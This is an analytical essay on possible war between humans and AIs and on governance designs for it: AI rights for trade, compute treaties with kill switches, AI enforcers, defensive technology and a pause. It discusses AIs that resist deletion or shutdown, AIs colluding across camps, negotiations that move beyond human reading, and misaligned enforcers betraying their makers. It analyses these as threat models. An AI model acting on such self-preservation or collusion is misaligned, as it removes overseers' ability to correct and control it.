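The two sides might disagree about who would win. An AI's test scores don't show how likely it is to win a war, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from. People who see AIs as mere tools may also be certain of victory and see no reason to bargain.

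AIs might also become much stronger after a deal and demand better terms, which gives humans a motive to attack early. Some of the most obvious compromises would shift the balance of power. AIs would be weaker in the next dispute if they accepted an off-switch, and a little stronger if humans let them improve themselves a little.

Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human armies have often kept to limits that both sides recognise without discussion, such as stopping at a coastline or not using poison gas. Fear of retaliation also protects civilians in human wars, but AIs might have no civilians or cities of their own, and their data centres might be inside human cities. It isn't clear, then, what humans could offer to leave alone in return for AIs sparing London.

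AIs wouldn't need a state of their own to fight. Goldstein thinks they could rebel inside existing countries, much as an ethnic group does when another group holds all the power. He expects the danger to be greatest if governments treat AIs as slaves.

His proposals include measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and keeping civilian AIs clearly separate from military ones. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 suggestion that rivals publish "price lists" for attacks. A list for humans and AIs might match each city with a data centre, so that both sides knew which data centre would be destroyed in retaliation for the destruction of a city.

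Two of his other proposals would have opposite effects on mixed camps. One is to give AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. That would put humans and AIs in separate states. The other is to give each AI a strong national identity within a human state, along with some legal and political rights, so that it wouldn't side with a government of AIs. If this worked, Brazilian AIs would side with Brazilians, and any war would be between mixed camps.

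Such identities might be easy to fake, however, as the false labels in Cassel and colleagues' tests were.

### Replacing attack with trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law currently pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. An AI is its owner's property. If its goals only partly match the owner's, the owner gains by deleting it and replacing it with one that matches better. An AI that foresees this gains by resisting, and the threat of further punishment hardly deters it, because it already expects to be shut down.

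They describe the result as a game. Each side can either attack, which means trying to remove the other's power permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The payoffs are invented numbers, and only their order matters.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000, AIs 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AIs 3,000 |

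Whatever the other side does, attacking pays more. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000 each.

A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Giving AIs a right not to be shut down wouldn't help much either. AIs would expect humans to revoke it, because it would burden humans and bring them little benefit.

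Salib and Goldstein instead want to give AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue anyone who harms them. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. Courts could enforce a deal of that size, and both sides would gain from it. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

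| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000, AIs 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans trade | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

A side that expects the other to trade now does best by trading too. But a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking, so peace depends on how much they trust each other. Let *q* be the chance, as humans see it, that the AIs will trade, and suppose long-term trade is worth 6,000 to humans. They can expect

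6,000*q* from trading

5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) from attacking

Trading is better if *q*, the humans' confidence in the AIs, is above 50%. If trade were worth 10,000, *q* would have to be above about 17%. If it were worth 5,100, *q* would have to be above about 91%.

This need for trust is one reason Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans could exploit weak AIs instead, so granting them rights would be a sacrifice, and therefore a believable sign that humans meant to cooperate.

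### Objections to the trade argument

In the model, a deal in the distant future is worth as much as a deal today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more deals were needed, but this is true only if both sides are patient enough. If each deal is worth a fraction *r* less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ *r*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.06%. An AI that made one deal a day could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer trade, but with one deal a year it could discount it by only 0.06%. Trade therefore has to be large compared with what an attack would win.

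Trade also must have no foreseeable end. If AIs knew when human work would become worthless to them, they could plan to attack at that point, and humans who expected this would have a reason to attack sooner.

Salib and Goldstein think people could stay useful even if AIs were better at everything. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even though she could do them herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI that was short of computer chips might similarly hire people to maintain its servers and use the chips for something more valuable. But this works only if people don't need whatever the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would do better to let people die and take the energy that keeps them alive.

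Rights could also make AIs more dangerous, since an AI with money could buy weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI strong enough to threaten humanity would attack anyway if it had no rights, so at worst rights would delay the war. They accept that the delay could make the war harder for humans to win. To prevent this, they would bar AIs from buying weapons or improving themselves without human oversight. Fines would deter AIs that had property to lose.

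This answer relies heavily on the claim that an AI without rights would attack. An AI that shared most of its owner's goals, or expected to lose, might never attack. Giving such an AI money and independence could create a new danger.

The model also leaves out mixed camps, because it treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic at first, because millions of copies of the first such AI could act as one. It is less realistic in a world with many AI powers, where contract and property rights for AIs might also help to create mixed camps. For example, an AI that owned part of a Kenyan power company would have a reason to defend Kenya, even against other AIs.

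### What the law says about AI persons

Salib and Goldstein point out that AIs currently have no legal rights or duties, however capable they are. Lawmakers have mostly moved away from changing this. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", but by 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems should not have legal personality. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny AIs legal personality. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop them from owning property or marrying.

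American courts have taken a similar view of property. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that a machine can't be the author of a work under copyright law. The court reasoned in part that the law treats authors as able to own property, which machines can't do.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2015 that American company law might let software control a company. Someone would set up the company, write rules binding it to follow the software's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this.

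A simpler method is for people to hold property on an AI's behalf. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media. The chatbot couldn't legally own the money, so it depended on its creator to hold it. Denying AIs property rights may therefore make them more dependent on particular humans, but it also leaves every AI without those rights, whichever country it works for.

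### How people feel about AIs

Mixed camps would be easier to form if people trusted or cared about AIs. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, by Jacy Reese Anthis, Janet Pauketat and colleagues (2025), reports on surveys of American adults. In 2023, one in five thought some AIs were already sentient, meaning able to have feelings, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AIs. But 69% wanted to ban sentient AI.

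These results don't measure support for Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which concerns contracts and property and doesn't require AIs to be sentient. They also come from a time when AIs were much less capable.

Attachment to AIs is already common among young people. Common Sense Media, an American charity that studies children's use of technology, reported in 2025 that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion. About a third of those users found talking to one at least as satisfying as talking to friends.

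Some adults are attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. But when OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement in early 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Few people would go to war for a chatbot, but these users were loyal to one AI and many resented its replacement, so their loyalty is a better basis for mixed camps than for a general alliance between people and AIs.

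### Do overlapping divisions prevent war?

Research on civil war gives some idea of what mixed camps might achieve. Suppose a country has two ethnic groups. If one is rich, lives in the north and follows one religion, while the other is poor, lives in the south and follows another, every division separates the same people. If each group includes rich and poor people from both regions and both religions, the divisions cut across each other.

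In *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, Joshua Gubler and Joel Selway (2012) found that civil war was on average nearly twelve times less likely in countries where class, region and religion cut across ethnicity. They argue that rebel leaders there have more trouble finding recruits, because people who share an ethnic group but little else have different complaints and different friends, which makes them harder to unite against another group.

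The study can't show that overlapping divisions caused all of this difference, because peace may also produce the overlap by giving people more chances to move, marry and do business across ethnic lines. The explanation may not apply to AIs, because an AI that can copy itself doesn't need to recruit anyone.

If the finding did carry over, mixed camps would make war between humans and AIs much less likely, because each kind would be divided by country, employer and interest. The camps might still fight each other. Two camps with the same mixture of humans and AIs could have separate territories, economies and armies, and all of these divisions would separate the same two sides.

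Both camps in the First World War were religiously mixed. Germany, which was mostly Protestant, fought alongside Catholic Austria-Hungary and the Muslim-ruled Ottoman Empire. Their enemies included Protestant Britain, Catholic France and Orthodox Russia. These alliances made a war between religions practically impossible, but they didn't prevent a war that killed about nine million soldiers.

Suppose there is a 10% risk of war between humans and AIs in some period and, independently, a 10% risk of war between camps. The chance of at least one war is then 19%. If mixing the camps made war between humans and AIs twelve times less likely and didn't change the other risk, the total would fall to about 11%, nearly all of it from war between camps. If having AI allies also made each camp bolder, and the risk of war between camps rose to 20%, the total would be about 21%, slightly above the original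 19%.

Reducing the risk of war between camps also requires ties between them. People and AIs in one camp could own companies in the other, or both camps could depend on the same suppliers. Both camps could also use AIs from the same family of models, which might understand each other well and be reluctant to fight. But that would also make it easier for the AIs in both camps to work together against the humans.

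### How the line could harden

Ruthenis expects misaligned AIs to join against humans because they can negotiate with each other better than with us. This could happen even if they began in opposing camps. Developers train most AIs on much of the same text, and AIs also think at similar speeds and can communicate directly. If two camps negotiated a ceasefire, their AIs might exchange thousands of proposals before any human had read the first one. The humans would have to rely on their own AIs to tell them what the other side had offered. Both governments do this in *AI 2027* and suffer for it.

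Humans might unite against AIs too. Goldstein warns that leaders could blame AIs for lost jobs and start a conflict to distract voters from other problems. People in every country could lose work to AIs, so this message could spread from one camp to the other.

A shared legal status could also unite AIs that had little else in common. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people rebelled in 1791, and many then fought for rival European powers. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave, fought for Spain against France, then changed sides in 1794, around the time France abolished slavery. When Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to regain control of the colony, several of Louverture's generals joined it. They turned against it later that year, after hearing that the French were restoring slavery in Guadeloupe. The war then ran largely along racial lines until Haiti became independent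 in 1804.

Nobody knows whether AIs would mind being owned the way people would. But an AI wouldn't need feelings to object to an owner who could delete it before it achieved its goals, and AIs in every camp would share that objection.

France won Louverture over by promising freedom, and a government that offered AIs rights might similarly win them over from its rivals. If AIs from every country joined it, its camp would be mixed, with nearly all the AIs and the people who supported their rights. The other camp would contain only humans, with no AIs to defend them.

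## Are there arrangements between one ruler and open rivalry?

Governments could aim for something between a single ruler and unrestrained rivalry. They could limit computing power by treaty, let a shared AI enforce the peace, put only the heaviest weapons under one authority, or make defence so strong that nobody can conquer anyone else. People would have to trust something different under each design, and two of them would in practice leave one dominant power.

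### Limiting computing power by treaty

Plan A in *AI 2040* is the most detailed proposal of this kind. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator, and the other countries could check what those companies were doing. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, which their owners could declare. The equipment for checking them would cost less than $10 billion at first and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

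Engineers still have to develop much of this equipment. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that government and industry work together on prototypes and build one data centre that outsiders can fully verify.

Inspectors can detect cheating but can't stop it, which is why Plan A makes new data centres easy to destroy. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* suggests putting Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. It also suggests that each country could hold a kill switch for its rival's data centres.

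The two governments would have to trust the inspections and be confident that the kill switches worked and that no outsider could hack them, but they wouldn't have to believe each other's promises. If one side left, each would again have the chips it had before the deal.

Hidden chips would therefore matter more after the deal collapsed than while it lasted. Suppose each country has 10 units of computing power when the deal begins and 200 when it ends, and one of them has hidden another 3. By the end of the deal, the hidden chips give it a lead of 1.5%. After both sides lose everything they built under the deal, the country with hidden chips has 13 units against 10, a lead of 30%.

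Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, warns that vulnerable data centres could tempt a government to attack first, seize them, or destroy them in a false alarm. A government with missile submarines can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, because the submarines would survive a surprise attack. A data centre in Mongolia can't be hidden, so an owner who thinks the rival is about to seize it has to destroy the machines at once or lose them.

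With a 2% chance each year of a false alarm that set off the destruction, the deal would have about an 82% chance of lasting ten years. Such a mistake would destroy machines instead of cities, a great advantage over nuclear deterrence, but it would also restart the race.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the AI Futures Project's scenario explains how countries would watch and threaten each other but hardly explains how they would make decisions together. One reader of the plan imagined a case that would need such a decision. India's regulator approves a training method meant to make a model more pleasant to use, and academics then notice that the model also seems smarter. Destroying billions of dollars' worth of chips over this would be absurd, but if the other countries ignored every such case, the limits would gradually become meaningless.

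The United States and China would both remain poles, since either could end the deal. But as long as they agreed, they could together overrule almost anyone else, so smaller countries might notice little difference from living under a single ruler.

Some campaigners want a treaty that bans superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, argues in a June 2026 essay for Persuasion that governments could enforce a ban because few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that builds the machines needed to print them, and Nvidia designs most of them. Satellites can also spot large data centres. If a country outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and export controls.

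The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* proposes an international body to monitor AI and enforce a ban on large training runs. The talk considers destroying a violator's infrastructure as a last resort. Members would need enough combined strength to do this to a great power, or the treaty would bind only weak countries.

All these treaties assume that building superintelligence takes many chips. Miotti thinks better algorithms and hardware could change that within a few years, and monitoring might then become impossible. Plan A is especially exposed to this because it requires companies to publish their research, so a method that needs fewer chips would reach everyone. Plan A aims for countries to get most of their progress from larger training runs, which are easier to count than ideas, but someone could still discover such a method.

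### Letting an AI enforce the treaty

A treaty would last longer if no country could break it. David Matolcsi, who expects a single military power to emerge, says this would require AI enforcers so strong that a government couldn't disable them even on its own territory. They would use force to stop anyone from building superintelligence or other terrible weapons, and to stop the major powers from invading each other. Humans could no longer defeat these AIs, which would give up their role only under conditions set out in the treaty, such as the agreement of all the major powers.

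Governments would all have to trust the AIs instead of each other. If the two sides built the AIs together and each could examine every part, either would find it harder to plant a secret loyalty. Joint construction would do less to prevent unintended misalignment, which leads Consensus-1 to betray both countries in *AI 2027*. Miotti reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimates people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models.

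Two governments could instead remain separate poles, each with its own AI, and let each AI read the other's code. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that do this. Engineers could write each program to keep the peace if it confirmed that the other would too. This can work for short programs, but nobody can yet read a large AI model well enough to predict what it would do in a crisis.

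With a single enforcer, no country could leave the treaty. The enforcer could overrule every government, so it would be the only pole, and only its own values would keep it from interfering in matters outside the treaty.

The rule for ending the arrangement would then be very important. If all nine nuclear powers had to agree to end it, and each had an independent 80% chance of wanting to, the chance that all nine would agree is about 13%. Requiring unanimity would prevent a reckless majority from releasing everyone to race again, but it could also keep a bad treaty in force indefinitely.

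### One authority for heavy weapons

A central authority could control only the weapons that can kill millions and leave countries to govern themselves in everything else. The Baruch plan of 1946 was an early proposal of this kind for nuclear technology. Matolcsi thinks Plan A would probably lead to something similar, because its members would have to deal with countries that stayed outside.

Matolcsi gives the example of AI making it easy for a small country such as Eritrea to develop biological weapons. The other countries could try to defend everyone against them. When Matolcsi asked a prominent AI safety researcher how, the researcher suggested large, comfortable bunkers, then microscopic robots that doctors would inject into everyone. Matolcsi expects voters to reject both ideas and ask why nobody stops Eritrea from making the weapons. He therefore thinks the members would prefer to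 have AIs monitor Eritrea, ideally with technology that protects people's privacy.

Nuclear powers that joined the coalition and gave up their arsenals might get a larger share of resources than similar countries that never had nuclear weapons. The coalition would have to defend itself against those that refused, or disarm them, perhaps with bee-sized drones that cut the wires in their weapons. Matolcsi would also give everyone the right to leave their country, and he suggests removing a few minor dictators if the whole UN Security Council agreed. Removing dictators has little to do with heavy weapons, so even in this sketch the authority's powers extend beyond its original purpose.

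Disarmed countries would have to trust the authority to respect its limits, because they couldn't force it to. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain gave assurances that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

The authority could be safer if several governments had to approve each use of force, but a country that tried to leave and rearm would still face an attack. The arrangement would in effect be unipolar, even if countries had a lot of freedom in other matters.

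### Making defence stronger

Vitalik Buterin and the Foresight Institute hope to make such an authority unnecessary. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin calls his approach d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including defensive and decentralised. He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filters that remove viruses and software that is mathematically proven to be secure. He cites Switzerland as an example, where mountains helped a loose federation of small cantons survive among much larger powers.

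*Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests several projects for the Foresight Institute and others to fund or promote:

- The US National Security Agency would tell American companies about flaws it had found in their software, and give them time to fix the flaws before it published them.
- Personal AIs would make deals on their owners' behalf, so that large groups could solve shared problems without a central authority.
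- Many specialised AIs, each excellent at one kind of research, would work together, so that nobody needed to build a single AI that could do everything.
- Owners would encrypt an AI so that its answers were unreadable until a human unlocked them. The essay says this isn't yet practical for large systems.

Nobody would have to trust a ruler. If one country abandoned the shared rules, the others would keep their defences, and the world would remain multipolar. But the arrangement would depend on defence keeping ahead of attack, even in the most careless country.

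Several layers of defence could help a great deal. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to release a deadly virus. If one layer stops 99% of them, about ten succeed. With two independent layers that each stop 99%, there is about a 90% chance that none succeeds, and with three, about 99.9%. But a superintelligence might find one method that defeats all three layers, and the extra layers would then add little.

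Besides defence, Buterin proposed an emergency brake in a follow-up essay in January 2025. It could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only if three international bodies all signed a permission each week. The same permission would cover every chip, so nobody could shut down a rival's chips and keep using their own. The bodies' only power would be to stop everyone's chips at once, which would make them much less dangerous than a world army. Countries would still have to trust the chipmakers not to sell chips that run without the permission.

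### Matolcsi's pause

Matolcsi finds an AI-backed monopoly on force alarming and would prefer countries to pause AI development before one exists. But if one country or coalition does become able to overpower all the rest, he thinks it should then stop AI development for a long time, since it would have no dangerous rival left to race. In Plan A, by contrast, the AIs go on to build far more capable successors in the 2040s.

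Matolcsi argues that keeping the peace requires less alignment than building superintelligence. The peacekeepers would only have to prevent wars, terrible weapons and more capable AIs. He says there are people he would trust to do this even if someone made a billion copies of them. He thinks AIs about as clever and well-meaning as the average researcher at an AI company might also manage it, given suitable checks and balances.

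He would be much more afraid to let the same AIs decide whether it was safe to go further. They would have to align their successors, which would have to align their own successors, and so on. If each generation had a 95% chance of getting this right, all ten of the first ten generations would succeed only about 60% of the time. Later generations might also think in concepts no human could follow, and be so persuasive that people could no longer get impartial advice from them.

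The claim is plausible, but peacekeeping would still require a lot of alignment, as Matolcsi accepts. AIs that could design weapons to defeat a nuclear power would probably also be good at acting independently, and they would need access to every country to watch for secret projects. Stopping at AIs of this capability would make failure less likely, but if they were misaligned, people could lose control as completely as they would to a superintelligence.

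One worry raised in the comments on his post was that the AIs' values might drift during a long pause. Matolcsi answered that he would be very surprised if AIs wise enough to be trusted to build superintelligence safely were too unwise to notice and stop this drift. This is a good reply to supporters of Plan A, but it doesn't reassure anyone who would trust the AIs with neither task.

Another participant thought the choice to pause would come too late, because once AIs controlled the weapons, humans would already be either safe or doomed and would no longer decide whether AI development continued. Matolcsi replied that there is a wide gap between AIs good enough to keep the peace and AIs good enough to decide what fills the galaxies, and that pausing between those two points could still save people from a mistake by well-meaning AIs.

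Stagnation is another danger, because a ruler who cared more about staying in power than improving the world might never end the pause. One reader would rather trust a thoughtful AI than today's political leaders or the heads of AI companies.

Matolcsi would accept some risk of permanent stagnation to avoid rushing, but suggests setting dates in advance for major steps. The next advance in AI might come after 100 years and the first ship to settle other stars might leave after 200, unless 80% of the population voted against that step at the time. This rule would let just over a fifth of humanity overrule the rest, and the ruler could still ignore the dates.

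Other readers asked why Matolcsi didn't call for a pause today, which would be simpler to explain and much safer. He agreed that sooner is better and described his proposal as a contingency plan. Such a plan could do harm, though, if leaders took it as permission to win the race first and stop afterwards. He also expects the winners to be tempted to continue. They would be rich, popular and used to seeing their AIs improve, and the AIs they had trained might advise them to go on.

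### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls them the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the two countries would also share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist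 in Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to tell each other about.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement didn't appear in any written statement after the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

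In November, the United States imposed new limits on China's access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast, made before the new limits, that smuggled chips would supply about 7% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. A treaty like Plan A would require China to declare those chips, even though it had obtained them by evading American controls.

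Trump also said he would stop American companies from building data centres abroad, but he hadn't yet discussed this with his advisers, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. That would rule out Plan A's suggestion of placing American data centres in Mongolia, though kill switches held by rivals could still work.

Six US companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). In December they agreed that each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The accord could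 make individual companies more careful, but it doesn't limit their computing power or give China any way to check on them.

| Design | What it would need first | What existed at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty limiting computing power | An agreed limit, a count of each side's chips, and inspectors | Talks and a planned incident channel, with no limit or inspections |
| AI that enforces a treaty | A treaty, and an AI that all the major powers trust | An unwritten agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, which points in the opposite direction |
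| One authority for heavy weapons | Nuclear powers that agree to disarm, or someone able to disarm them | Nine nuclear-armed states, and a US president who opposes "globalist regulation" of AI |
| Stronger defences | Defensive technology that works and spreads widely | Scattered research, some secure software, and voluntary audits of six companies |

According to Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow for now. He says the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

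The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaties limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences nine years later, in 1972. If AI diplomacy also took nine years, a treaty would come in 2035. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if nobody intervenes.
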